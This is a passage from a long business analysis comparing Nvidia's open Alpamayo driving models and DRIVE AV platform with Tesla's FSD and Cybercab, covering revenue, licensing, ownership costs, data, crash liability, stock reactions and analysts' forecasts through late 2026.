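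| Car | Carmaker; the buyer pays | Buyer | Tesla; the buyer pays | Buyer, who then loses FSD |
| Customer account | Carmaker bills the driver | Driver can cancel but can't install a rival system | Tesla bills the driver | Driver can cancel but can't install a rival system |
| Ride service | An operator such as Uber; passengers pay | Operator | Tesla; passengers pay | Tesla |

Nvidia's model gives more choice to carmakers but not to drivers. Mercedes-Benz uses Nvidia, Momenta and Wayve in what it calls a "multi-partner approach", but someone who has bought a CLA can't replace Nvidia's DRIVE AV with software from Momenta or Wayve.

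The companies also have different plans for robotaxis. Nvidia announced in 2025 that it and Uber were aiming for 100,000 Level 4 vehicles, with expansion starting in 2027. Uber would handle the passengers, and Nvidia would not need to own any of the cars. Tesla runs its own ride service, and Musk said in October 2026 that it would keep the "vast majority" of its Cybercabs, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription* (2026).

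### Cars bring in about 1% of Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia last reported automotive revenue separately for the quarter that ended on 25 January 2026, three weeks after its CES announcements. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* lists that revenue as $604 million, or 0.9% of the company's $68.1 billion total. For the full fiscal year, automotive revenue was $2.35 billion, or 1.1% of $215.9 billion.

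Nvidia then changed its reporting to two categories, Data Center and Edge Computing. Edge Computing combines cars with PCs, game consoles, workstations, mobile-network base stations and robots. In the latest quarter, which ended on 25 October 2026, it brought in $8.2 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion total revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so cars must have accounted for less than about 7%.

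In the January quarter, automotive sales made up about 10% of revenue from the products Nvidia now counts as Edge Computing. If that share was the same in the October quarter, automotive sales would have brought in roughly $850 million, or 0.7% of Nvidia's revenue. The figure could be lower, because automotive revenue grew only 6% year over year in the January quarter, while Nvidia's total revenue grew 73%.

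Carmakers also buy Nvidia's data-centre computers, but Nvidia does not count those sales as automotive revenue. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said on the August earnings call that the car industry had spent $8 billion over 12 months on systems for its own premises (FactSet, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). That is more than three times Nvidia's automotive revenue in fiscal 2026.

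Tesla may account for a large part of the $8 billion. Kress did not break the figure down by customer, but in May 2024 she cited Tesla's cluster of 35,000 Nvidia chips as an example when discussing demand from carmakers. The $8 billion therefore shows that developing self-driving software takes a lot of Nvidia hardware, but it is much weaker evidence that carmakers are buying the hardware because of Alpamayo.

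### How a free model could sell computers

A carmaker can pay people to label the useful moments in video from its test cars, or it can have Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 Super model label them. Nvidia says using the model cuts the work from months to days. The carmaker then uses the large model to train a smaller one, tests the smaller model in simulation and installs it in a car. Alpamayo 2 Super is free, but the carmaker needs data-centre computers for labelling, training and simulation, and an in-car computer to run the smaller model, both of which Nvidia sells.

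Giving the model away also makes it easier for smaller companies to start. A carmaker that cannot afford to train a 32-billion-parameter model can adapt an existing one and buy hardware it would not otherwise have needed.

This strategy is weakest at the last step, because Alpamayo's current licence allows a carmaker to train a small model with Nvidia's large one and run it on another company's chip. Nvidia is relying on carmakers to stay because its models, simulator and car computer work together, and moving to another chip takes engineering time. That may be enough to keep a carmaker in a hurry, but one that sells millions of cars could save more on a cheaper chip than the extra engineering would cost.

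Nvidia reported more than 500,000 downloads of Alpamayo by August. The downloads show interest, but they can include students, researchers, and engineers who download the model many times. The number of production cars with software trained from Alpamayo would better measure whether the strategy works.

### What "open" meant at each release

An AI model can be open in several ways. Its developer can publish the weights (the trained parameters), the code that runs the model, the code that trains it, and the training data. The licence determines what others may do with each.

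Nvidia released the weights of Alpamayo 1 for non-commercial use and the code that runs the model under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. It also released the AlpaSim simulator and a small fraction of its driving data. A university could study the model and a carmaker could evaluate it, but the carmaker needed a separate agreement to use the weights in a product.

Nvidia changed the terms in August 2026, when it released Alpamayo 2 Super under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation that lets companies adapt the model, redistribute it and sell products based on it. It also applied the licence to the earlier models, so a company that had experimented with Alpamayo 1 could now use it commercially without asking Nvidia for permission. Nvidia also published training recipes and its automatic labelling tools.

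Nobody outside Nvidia can rebuild Alpamayo 2 Super from scratch, because Nvidia has not released all of the video used to train it. DRIVE AV is also still a commercial product. Opening Alpamayo has therefore helped companies that want to write their own driving software more than those that want to buy it finished, as Mercedes-Benz did.

### Is Nvidia the Android of self-driving?

Electrek's comparison with Android fits Nvidia's basic strategy. Nvidia gives away Alpamayo and earns its money from hardware, just as Google gives phone makers the core of Android and earns its money elsewhere.

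Nvidia may also gain something like Google's app store through its agreement, announced in November, to buy Hugging Face, the website where developers download Alpamayo and many competing models. The purchase would mainly bring Nvidia closer to developers, though, rather than give it a share of what users spend, as Google gets from its app store.

The comparison with Android is weaker in other respects. Android became hard to challenge partly because developers wrote apps for the system with the most users, and users chose the system with the most apps. Driving software has no equivalent, because a CLA does not become more useful to its owner when another carmaker also uses DRIVE AV, unless the two carmakers pool their driving data.

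Driving software is also much harder to move between products than a phone app. If a carmaker mounts a camera 20 centimetres lower than on the previous model, the software may misjudge distances, so engineers have to test it again and sometimes retrain it. Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz have been working together since 2020.

Finally, the comparison of Tesla to Apple and Nvidia to Google is inexact because Tesla buys training chips from Nvidia, while Apple does not depend on Google for the computers it uses to design the iPhone. Nvidia might be closer to a company that sells ovens to restaurants and publishes free recipes, with Tesla as a restaurant that has bought a great many of the ovens but uses its own recipes.

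### What a driver would pay over three years

In January 2026, Mercedes-Benz announced MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO for the United States at $3,950 for three years, with monthly and yearly prices to follow, according to Claims Journal's *Mercedes to Offer Autonomous Driving Tech for US City Streets* (2026). At the time, Tesla sold FSD for $8,000 outright or $99 a month, but it stopped offering the outright purchase after 14 February. Fortune (2026) saw this as the end of Musk's claim that FSD was an "appreciating asset" that owners should buy before the price rose.

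The subscription still cost $99 a month in October, as Stumpf reported in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*. These are the costs over three years at the announced prices, before tax:

| Product | Initial price | Monthly fee | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO | $3,950 | None | $3,950 |
| FSD (Supervised) | None | $99 | $3,564 |
| Cybercab, including the car | $29,990 | $299 | $40,455 |

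Over three years, FSD costs $386 less than the Mercedes-Benz package, or about $11 a month, so a small price rise would make it the more expensive of the two. Musk has warned that the subscription will cost more as FSD improves, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla To Cease One-Time Sale Of FSD In Favor Of Subscription Model*. If Tesla charged $99 a month for the first year and $129 a month after that, the three-year total would be $4,284. Mercedes-Benz could also change its price before the national launch, since it announced the $3,950 figure more than a year in advance.

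The Mercedes-Benz system effectively costs less for buyers who would otherwise have bought the simpler Drive Assist. The car-buying site Edmunds reports that the package is $2,000 more than Drive Assist and includes three years of service and updates, so these buyers pay about $56 a month extra for a car that can follow a whole route. Tesla's subscription suits people who want the system only occasionally. A driver who uses FSD for one three-month road trip pays $297.

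Buying a Cybercab is different because the $299 monthly fee is compulsory. *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (Klender, 2026) reports that the purchase price includes the first month, which leaves 35 payments over three years. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, so an owner who stops paying can't use it, as *Tesla's Cybercab Has A Very Steep Monthly Ownership Cost You Can't Avoid* (Greenbaum, 2026) explains. The contract also restricts the car to areas that Tesla chooses and can change, and owners need Tesla's permission to earn money from rides. Musk has called the fee too high and suggested about $115, which would cut the three-year total to about $34,000. The order page still listed $299 in mid-November.

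Both carmakers install the hardware before they know which buyers will pay for the software. According to J.D. Power, a market research company, every CLA has the necessary sensors, though the system is optional. If only one buyer in ten takes the package, that buyer's $3,950 has to help pay for the sensors in ten cars. Tesla is in a strong position here because 75% of its North American deliveries in the third quarter of 2026 included FSD, up from 55% in the second.

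Tesla reported 1.74 million FSD subscriptions worldwide in October. At $99 a month, they would bring in about $2.1 billion a year, slightly less than Nvidia's automotive revenue in fiscal 2026. The real amount must be lower because Tesla's count includes people who bought FSD outright and no longer pay for it (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*).

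Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz have said that they share software revenue, but they don't publish how they split the $3,950. Suppose, hypothetically, that Nvidia received half and Mercedes-Benz sold 200,000 packages a year. Nvidia would earn $395 million a year, about 0.3% of its revenue in the October quarter alone, so even a very successful CLA would hardly affect its results. Giving up half the income from one of the car's main selling points would matter much more to Mercedes-Benz.

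### Who keeps the driving data

Besides footage from customers' cars, Tesla collects data from its robotaxis. Its *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* tells early riders that it gathers data from cameras inside and outside the car, and from sound detection, for research and development. Tesla does not have to negotiate with another company over this data.

Under Nvidia's model, the data is divided among carmakers. One of Nvidia's selling points for Alpamayo is that companies keep control of their data and can train the model on it privately. The arrangement for DRIVE AV is less clear. According to Edmunds, Mercedes-Benz adds new situations to its own repository and sends what the system has learned to other cars. But the companies have not published how much footage Nvidia receives or whether Nvidia can use it to improve software for other carmakers.

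Nvidia's data-sharing terms with carmakers could decide whether it ever matches Tesla's supply of recorded rare situations. Suppose five carmakers use Nvidia's software, and each one's customers drive 400 million miles a year with it. If a dangerous situation arises once every 10 million miles, each carmaker would record about 40 examples a year. Nvidia could train on all 200 only if the five agreed to share them, and carmakers have good reason not to help their competitors. Counting all the cars that use Nvidia's technology will therefore exaggerate its advantage in data.

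### Who answers for a crash

The driver is responsible for a car running either company's Level 2 system. Tesla says in its US terms for FSD that drivers are "always responsible for the safe operation of the vehicle". The terms require arbitration for disputes and cap Tesla's reimbursement at one monthly payment, currently $99. In its terms for the United Arab Emirates, Tesla accepts that they do not limit its mandatory liability for defects, so an owner's rights depend partly on the country.

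Such a contract does not bind a pedestrian hit by the car. In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash in which Autopilot was active, even though the jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver. Tesla said it would appeal.

If a fault in DRIVE AV contributed to a similar crash, the victim's family would probably sue Mercedes-Benz, whose name is on the car. Mercedes-Benz might then try to recover any damages from Nvidia under their contract. The family could also sue Nvidia directly, but would have to show which company's work had failed, which could be difficult because a badly mounted camera and a badly trained network can cause the same late braking.

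When a Tesla-owned Cybercab crashes, there is no driver to blame, and Tesla is the carmaker, software developer and operator, so it has nobody to pass the cost to. Responsibility is harder to settle for a privately owned Cybercab, because the owner has to pay for insurance but has no brake pedal to stop the car. If a robotaxi combines Uber's service, Nvidia's software and another company's car, each company could argue that one of the others was at fault. Insurance Business' *Tesla Cybercab production begins as shake-up for rideshare insurance looms* predicts that demand will shift from drivers' own policies towards cover for fleets and defective products.

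### How quickly each company can correct a fault

Tesla can correct software faults quickly because it writes, tests and distributes the software itself. In October 2021 it sent a new test version of FSD to about 11,700 cars, and some began braking for no reason. Tesla withdrew it within hours and had a corrected version ready two days later. Such speed is also dangerous, since the faulty version had reached those cars just as easily.

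When Mercedes-Benz finds a fault in DRIVE AV, Nvidia may have to change the software, and Mercedes-Benz then has to check the change in each affected model before sending it out. An urgent correction could presumably go out before the next routine update. If several carmakers share the faulty software, each would have to go through this process. The extra check takes time, but it gives a second company a chance to notice a bad update.

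Building the whole car does not guarantee that Tesla can quickly solve hard problems, such as FSD's difficulties in poor visibility, and software updates cannot remove the hardware limits of its older cars.

### Why carmakers have not licensed FSD

Tesla could combine the two business models by selling FSD to other carmakers, and Musk has tried. In July 2023 he told investors that Tesla was in early talks with a major carmaker. In November 2025 he wrote on X that he had offered FSD to other manufacturers and they didn't want it. He complained that those that did get in touch proposed tiny projects five years away, with requirements unworkable for Tesla. Tesla had not announced any licensees by then.

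Carmakers had reasons to hesitate over licensing FSD. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said in June 2025 that his company considered lidar "mission critical", which FSD does not use. A licensee would probably also need Tesla's cameras and computer, or a version of FSD adapted to its own hardware. Above all, it would be paying a direct competitor for one of the main attractions of its cars, and might have to share its driving data with that competitor. Nvidia doesn't sell cars, which makes it a safer supplier even if FSD is the better system.

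### Tesla as Nvidia's customer

Musk expects Tesla to have spent about $10 billion on Nvidia's training hardware by the end of 2026. That is more than four times Nvidia's automotive revenue for fiscal 2026, though Tesla's spending built up over several years. In November 2025, Huang listed Tesla among AI pioneers and said virtually all of them were Nvidia customers, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia therefore has little reason to want Tesla's self-driving programme to fail.

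Tesla is trying to rely less on outside chips. Its next car computer, AI5, is due to replace AI4, and AI6 will follow. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for Samsung to manufacture AI6 in Texas. That autumn, Musk said that Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would both make AI5, and that Tesla would not have enough AI5 chips to switch its car production to them before mid-2027.

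Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips are mainly for running trained models in its cars and humanoid robots. Musk has said they could also do some training, but in October 2025 he said Tesla was not about to replace Nvidia. If the chips do well, Tesla might buy fewer Nvidia chips for each model it trains, but it could still spend more in total because it keeps training larger models.

### What each business model puts at risk

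A carmaker that chooses Nvidia depends on a supplier for whom cars are a minor business. It has to select the computer years before a model goes on sale and support it for years afterwards, and Nvidia's priorities could change in that time. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Huang, who championed self-driving at Nvidia, has stepped down as chief executive and that Kress is filling in. However, Nvidia has stayed in the car business through many years of modest sales.

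S&P Global sees a related risk in Alpamayo, which moves Nvidia from supplying computers and supporting software towards supplying the car's intelligence. If several brands drive in much the same way, each will find it harder to charge extra for the technology. Mercedes-Benz has limited its dependence on any one supplier by using three, but it then has to integrate and test three systems and explain to customers why they differ.

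Tesla avoids those problems by paying for everything itself. In January 2026 it told investors to expect more than $20 billion of capital spending that year. If it owned 100,000 Cybercabs, the number of vehicles Nvidia and Uber are aiming for, the cars would be worth about $3 billion at list price. It would also have to charge, clean and repair them, whether or not enough passengers came.

Tesla has also bet its whole fleet on cameras alone. If they prove inadequate for driverless cars, it might have to add sensors to millions of vehicles or give up on making them driverless. Nvidia could sell the same computers to carmakers that use lidar and to those that don't. Tesla takes the greater risk, but it would keep nearly all the income from a successful robotaxi service, while Nvidia would share the income from one with a carmaker and a ride-hailing company.

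## How did investors and analysts react?

Tesla's shares fell 4.1% on 6 January 2026, the first full trading day after Nvidia's announcements. Nvidia's news was probably the main cause, but moves of that size are fairly common for Tesla, and most of the fall reversed the previous day's rise. Analysts disagreed over whether Nvidia threatened Tesla, and most of those whose views the press reported kept their ratings. By 20 November the shares were about a fifth below their 6 January price, though self-driving was only one of several influences.

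### Closing prices around the announcements

| Date | Tesla close | Tesla's change on the day | Nvidia close | S&P 500's change on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | $449.72 | | | |
| 2 January | $438.07 | −2.6% | $188.85 | +0.2% |
| 5 January | $451.67 | +3.1% | $188.12 | +0.6% |
| 6 January | $432.96 | −4.1% | $187.28 | +0.6% |

The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, shows how the wider market moved. Tesla's year-end price comes from Macrotrends' *Tesla - 16 Year Stock Price History* (2026), and its 2 January close from The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, Jan. 2* (2026). Both companies' 6 January prices come from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). *Tesla (TSLA) in 2026* (2026) confirms Tesla's 5 January close, and *Nvidia (NVDA) in 2026* (2026) gives Nvidia's 2 January close.

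Tesla shares rose 3.1% on Monday 5 January and fell 4.1% on Tuesday 6 January, leaving them 1.2% below their close on 2 January. Most reports gave only Tuesday's fall. The shares had also been falling before CES, losing 8% between their record close of $489.88 on 16 December and the end of the year.

Tesla rose about 1% to $437.40 on 7 January, according to Oninvest's *Musk refused to believe in Tesla and Nvidia competing*, though this was probably an intraday price. Macrotrends lists $431.41 as Tesla's lowest close of the year up to 14 January, so the stock must have closed below its 6 January price at least once in the following six sessions. By 14 January it was back up to $439.17, slightly above its 2 January price.

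Nvidia's shares barely moved, slipping 0.45% on 6 January and rising 1.3% during trading the next day. Briefing.com linked the early interest in Nvidia on 6 January to the company's new Rubin chips for data centres. NVIDIA (2026) reported $62.3 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended that month, about 100 times its automotive revenue.

Tesla's shares fell $18.71, which cut the company's value by roughly $60 billion, more than 25 times what Nvidia earned from cars in a year. Adding that $60 billion to Nvidia's value would have raised its share price by about 1.3%, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement. Nvidia's flat share price therefore doesn't show that investors thought little of its driving software.

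Some smaller companies moved much more. Uber, which Nvidia had named as interested in Alpamayo, rose 6%. Hesai, a Chinese lidar maker, rose 10.5%, and Visteon, which makes dashboard electronics, rose 4.7%. Another lidar maker, Aeva, was up as much as 37%, according to Sherwood News' *Nvidia’s autonomous tech gives other automakers a chance to take on Tesla* (2026). All three suppliers had new partnerships with Nvidia.

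Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance systems to carmakers, competes with Nvidia more directly than Tesla does. In *NVIDIA’s Driving Model Poses a Challenge to Mobileye*, Schweiger (2026) saw Alpamayo as a threat to Mobileye but helpful to Israeli sensor and simulation companies. Mobileye's shares rose 0.5% to close at $12.24 on 7 January, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, Jan. 7* (2026). This is weak evidence of how Nvidia's announcement affected the shares, because Mobileye announced a $900 million purchase of a robotics company the same day.

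### Was the fall unusual?

To test whether news moved a share, financial researchers estimate what the share would have done without the news and subtract that from what it did. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

β (beta) measures how strongly a share tends to follow the market. A share with a β of 2 usually rises about 2% when the market rises 1%. α (alpha) is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move. Over a single day it is close enough to zero to ignore.

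Google Finance (2026) gave Tesla's β as 1.74 in November. The S&P 500 rose 0.62% on 6 January, so the calculation for that day is:

- expected return = 0 + 1.74 × 0.62% = 1.08%
- abnormal return = −4.14% − 1.08% = −5.22%

Tesla therefore did about five percentage points worse than expected from the market's rise. Whether that is a lot depends on how much the share usually moves. Tesla's annualised volatility was 46.72% in the year to 21 August 2026, according to *Tesla Inc. (TSLA) — Price History* (2026). Dividing that by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, gives a usual daily swing (one standard deviation) of 2.9%.

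The abnormal return on 6 January was 1.8 times that swing. If Tesla's daily returns followed a bell curve, a move at least that large, up or down, would come about once every 13 trading days. As a check, the closes listed by Stock Alarm (2026) for the ten sessions from 4 to 15 May include a rise of 4.0% and a fall of 4.8%.

The choice of β makes little difference. The abnormal return is −4.8% with a β of 1 and −5.7% with a β of 2.5. The usual swing matters more, because the 2.9% figure includes movements Tesla shares with the whole market, which the formula has already removed from the return. If the S&P 500 typically moves 0.8% a day, Tesla's own swing is about 2.6%, and the abnormal return is twice that. Researchers commonly require a move of at least 1.96 times the swing to call it statistically significant, so Tesla's fall is borderline.

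A proper study would also estimate β and the swing from data before 6 January. The figures here come from later in 2026, and Tesla's volatility may have been different in the months before CES.

The same method gives abnormal returns of −2.9% for 2 January and +2.0% for 5 January. The combined abnormal return for 5 and 6 January is about −3.2%, which is smaller than the usual two-day swing. That figure better reflects how much shareholders lost, but the figure for 6 January alone is still the better test of the news, since Nvidia's announcement is unlikely to have caused the rise on 5 January.

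One day's return cannot separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrive together, but other companies' shares offer some evidence. Weak car sales could explain Tesla's fall, but not Uber's 6% rise on the same day. A belief that more companies would soon be able to run robotaxis explains both. It also fits the rises in Hesai and Aeva, although their own deals with Nvidia would have lifted them anyway.

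### Deliveries, BYD and a high share price

Tesla delivered 418,227 cars in the fourth quarter of 2025, nearly 16% fewer than a year earlier and about 16,000 below analysts' estimates, according to Green (2026) in *Closing Bell*. Tesla published the figure on 2 January, and its shares fell 2.6% that day. On 5 January they closed above their year-end price. Because the shares had already recovered, the delivery figure probably doesn't explain their fall in the next session, on 6 January.

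The explanation that BYD had overtaken Tesla has the same problem, because investors could work that out once they had Tesla's total on 2 January. The Chinese company sold 2.26 million electric cars in 2025, compared with Tesla's 1.64 million, and became the world's largest seller.

Tesla's sales in Europe are a more plausible cause of the share-price fall, because national figures for December came out in the first days of January. Invezz's *Tesla stock down 3% today* (2026) reported falls of almost 48% in Germany, 66% in France and 71% in Sweden. Some investors may have first seen these figures on 6 January. But Tesla registered only 19,390 cars in Germany in 2025, about 1% of its worldwide deliveries, so the German figures alone could hardly justify a $60 billion loss in market value.

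A high valuation can't explain the timing either, because Tesla's shares were just as expensive on 5 January, when they rose. It does explain why news about self-driving could move them so much. In March, iTiger's *Tesla Stock Rises After Buy Upgrade* (2026) reported that Alexander Perry of Bank of America attributed about 70% of his $460 price target (his estimate of the share price in a year's time) to robotaxis and FSD. An investor who valued Tesla this way and cut the value of self-driving by 6% would have lowered their estimate for the whole company by 4.2%, so a small change in expectations could have caused the fall on 6 January.

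"Deliveries barely matter anymore," Alexander Potter of the investment bank Piper Sandler wrote in January, in a note quoted by The Edge Singapore. He expected progress in AI and robotics to determine how Tesla's shares did in 2026. If much of the market agreed, a new rival in self-driving could easily have affected them more than a bad quarter for car sales.

### Analysts who saw Tesla's lead shrinking

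Freda Duan, a partner at the investment firm Altimeter Capital, argued that Nvidia had weakened Tesla's position. Asianet Newsable's *Is Tesla’s Autonomy Premium At Risk?* (2026) reported her comments on 7 January. She said Nvidia had worked on self-driving for years with mixed results, but was offering the full decision-making system for the first time. If the system worked, she said, Tesla's eventual market share would probably be smaller. She estimated that Tesla had spent $3 billion to $4 billion on training in 2024 and would need about $5 billion a year to keep its edge.

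Duan also thought the uncertainty could lead investors to apply a higher discount rate to Tesla. The discount rate is the annual percentage by which investors mark down expected future profits. At a rate of 10%, a profit of $100 in ten years is worth $38.55 today. At 11% it is worth $35.22, or 9% less. Tesla's shares could therefore fall even if investors expected the same profits, because they had become less sure of them.

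She said most conclusions would be educated guesswork until the software had been on the road, and named the Mercedes-Benz CLA as the first real test. She also pointed out that many existing cars have only one or two cameras, so carmakers would need new hardware before they could use Nvidia's system.

Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research was far more pessimistic about Tesla. *Analyst Forecasts 95% Tesla Stock Drop to $25.28* lists Nvidia's entry among the pressures on the company, along with falling deliveries and slow progress with FSD. A target that low implies that nearly all of Tesla's market value is unjustified whatever Nvidia does, so it is poor evidence of how much the January announcements mattered.

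### Analysts who saw no near threat

Pierre Ferragu of New Street Research raised his price target for Tesla from $520 to $600 on the day its shares fell, according to Ad Hoc News (2026). He took the news from CES as support for Tesla's decision to rely only on cameras. Nvidia's announcements there are weak evidence for that view, since the CLA also has radar and Nvidia's Level 4 platform includes lidar.

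Andrew Percoco, who covers Tesla for Morgan Stanley, made a stronger argument. He accepted that Nvidia gave carmakers a cheaper way to develop self-driving, but said they would need years to fit and synchronise the sensors, prove the system safe and lower its cost, according to a summary of his note in The Gentle Light's *Tesla's autonomy lead seen as years ahead*. The note was circulating on X by 12 January, according to Blockchain News (2026). The delay of the CLA's software to 2027 supports his argument so far.

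Percoco also thought Tesla's millions of cars gave it an advantage in training data that others would struggle to match. Teslarati's *Tesla analyst teases self-driving dominance in new note* quotes him on Tesla's lead: "It's not even close." Although he thought Tesla was years ahead, he kept his rating at Equal Weight, which is roughly a recommendation to hold, and his target at $425, which was below the share price even after its recent fall. Benzinga's *Tesla Stock Hits The Brakes* reported that he had downgraded Tesla in December, before CES, because he thought the share price already reflected high expectations for its AI.

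Other analysts were more concerned with Tesla's existing business. On 15 January Goldman Sachs repeated its Neutral rating and forecast fewer deliveries for 2026 than most of its competitors did. The next day Barclays described the 2025 performance of Tesla and Rivian, another US electric carmaker, as "heavy on the narrative, with fundamentals seemingly an afterthought". Ahmed (2026) reports both views in *Barclays Says Tesla's (TSLA) Fundamentals Are Taking a Back Seat*.

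Analysts already disagreed widely about Tesla, and Nvidia added comparatively little to that disagreement. In January, HSBC's price target was $131 and the brokerage Wedbush's was $600, according to Particle.news' *Tesla Stock Falls After Nvidia Unveils Open-Source Self-Driving AI*. With Tesla at $432.96, HSBC's target implied a fall of 70% and Wedbush's a rise of 39%. Neither firm had changed its rating.

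### Shares and forecasts by late 2026

Tesla's shares fell to $345.62 on 9 April, recovered to $435.79 by the end of May, and then lost 26% in July. On 20 November they closed at $345.82, down 20% since 6 January and 23% since the start of the year. The S&P 500 was about 5% higher around the end of November than on 6 January, so the wider market does not explain the decline.

Nvidia's shares did better over the part of the year for which its prices are comparable. They reached $235.74 on 14 May and closed July at $195.04, up 4.6% since the start of the year, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Stock Chart & Stock Price History*. Nine-tenths of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centres, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of its driving software.

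Tesla's decline also doesn't show what investors thought of FSD. Tesla was putting robotaxis into more cities during the same months, which should have helped the shares if self-driving was all that mattered. Duan had expected the CLA to provide the first real evidence about Nvidia's approach, but ordinary American buyers still couldn't get the car with the relevant software. So since January investors had learned a good deal about Tesla's business but very little about how well Nvidia's customers could compete with it.

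Even after the decline, Tesla's shares were far more expensive relative to profit than other carmakers' shares. On 20 November, Tesla's share price was 380 times its annual profit per share of $0.91. General Motors traded at about eight times its profit in January. At that multiple, Tesla's shares would have been worth less than $8, so nearly all of the company's value depended on businesses that had yet to earn much, including robots and robotaxis. *Tesla Stock Price Prediction* (Jadeja, 2026) also noted on 28 November that the valuation remained very high while the shares kept falling.

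Analysts' views moved less than the price, with some exceptions:

| Firm | Early 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GLJ Research | $25.28 | Sell, $24.86 |
| HSBC | Reduce, $131 | Hold, $359 |
| Morgan Stanley | Equal Weight, $425 | Hold, $410 |
| Piper Sandler | Overweight, $500 | Buy, $475 |
| Barclays | Equal Weight | Buy, $450 |
| Goldman Sachs | Neutral | Hold, $360 |

Google Finance, the source of the autumn figures, uses "hold" for ratings such as Equal Weight and Neutral. HSBC changed its view the most. It had cut its price target for Tesla to $119 by March, according to TIKR's *HSBC Warns Tesla Stock Could Plunge 70% as Analysts Cut Price Targets*, and then tripled it by 20 November, when it also raised its rating. Tesla's shares fell 7.6% that day, so the day's most visible news doesn't always explain a move in the share price.

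Analysts' average price target for Tesla barely changed, from $405.94 in January to $407.47 in November. The share price fell, so the target went from below the share price to 18% above it. The number of analysts who recommended selling fell from seven to two, though the two counts may not cover the same firms. Some analysts may have stopped recommending a sale because the shares were cheaper rather than because they thought better of Tesla's technology.

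On 7 December Tesla and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, announced that they had ended merger talks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* that Tesla's shares fell more than 10%. The fall was more than twice as large as the one on 6 January, and self-driving was not the cause. Analysts thought Tesla's high valuation might have contributed to the breakdown of the talks, according to Stumpf in *Tesla And SpaceX Aren't Merging After All*. Despite the fall, the Canadian bank RBC kept its $480 target and Outperform rating, according to dpa-AFX's *RBC stuft Tesla auf 'Outperform'* (2026).

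## Will other carmakers catch up with Tesla by using Nvidia's technology?

Carmakers that use Nvidia's technology could be selling credible alternatives to supervised FSD in the United States in 2027, several years earlier than Elon Musk predicted. Cars that drive without supervision will probably take longer. Carmakers and ride-hailing companies announced many plans with Nvidia in 2026, but as of December most still had no launch date. The Lucid robotaxis that had begun driving in California with nobody at the wheel ran software from another company, Nuro.

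### What Musk and Huang said

On 5 January 2026, the day of Huang's keynote, someone posted a transcript of it on X. Musk replied that Nvidia's plan was "exactly what Tesla is doing", ThePrint reported. He predicted that Nvidia would reach 99% without much trouble but would find the remaining rare cases, the "long tail of the distribution", extremely difficult. In other replies, quoted in Tesla North's *Elon Musk*, he wrote that he was "not losing any sleep" and hoped Nvidia would succeed.

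Musk's claim that Tesla was already doing the same thing was at least partly true. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said in early January that FSD already used some reasoning to choose a new route around construction and to handle parking, and that more would come that quarter.

Huang learned of Musk's reply during a Bloomberg Television interview on 6 January. He said he "wouldn't be surprised" if Tesla's software could reason, and called it the most advanced self-driving stack in the world. He added that it was "somewhat secondary" whether FSD showed its reasoning, because Tesla was already using end-to-end AI.

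Teslarati's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang explains difference between Tesla FSD and Alpamayo* quotes a question-and-answer session at CES in which Huang said that he used FSD himself and that it worked incredibly well. "Nvidia doesn't build self-driving cars," he said. "We build the full stack so others can." He named Tesla as a customer for training systems, and Waymo, the Chinese carmaker XPeng and the self-driving company Nuro as customers for computers in vehicles. He expected hundreds of millions of cars to have "great autonomous capability" within ten years.

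Huang had a good commercial reason to be polite about Tesla, which buys billions of dollars' worth of his chips. His praise is still informative, because he was promoting a competing product that week and could have changed the subject.

Later on 6 January, Musk wrote that self-driving takes several years to go from when it "sort of works" to when it is much safer than a human. He expected established carmakers to fit the necessary hardware to large numbers of cars only "several years after that". He concluded that Nvidia's technology might put competitive pressure on Tesla "in 5 or 6 years, but probably longer", which means 2031 at the earliest.

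Musk was adding two periods together when he said "after that", so if each takes three years, the total is six. But if carmakers install the hardware while the software is still improving, both steps could be finished in three years.

### How far is 99% from safer than a human?

Musk didn't specify what the 99% measured. If he meant trips, the software fails on one in 100. Someone who drives to work and back five days a week would have to take over about once every ten weeks, which is easy to tolerate in a Level 2 car.

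A robotaxi that makes 25 trips a day would fail every four days, with nobody in the driver's seat to help. For a fleet of 1,000 such cars and an average trip of 10 miles, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Trips completed without a failure | Average distance between failures | Failures per day across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,000 miles | 250 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 miles | 25 |
| 99.99% | 100,000 miles | 2.5 |
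| 99.999% | 1 million miles | 0.25 |

Most failures would not be crashes. A car might wait ten minutes behind a parked delivery van, for example, without hurting anyone. How far 99% is from the safety of a human driver therefore depends on how many failures would end in a serious collision if no driver stepped in.

Tesla says the US average on highways is one major collision every 1.5 million miles. If software failed every 1,000 miles and one failure in ten led to a major collision, it would have a major collision every 10,000 miles. It would have to improve 150-fold to match the US average. Each halving of the failure rate doubles the distance between collisions, so this would take log₂(150), or about 7.2, halvings. If the failure rate halved every six months, a pace made up for illustration, that would take about 3.6 years.

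The same calculation gives these results for other assumptions:

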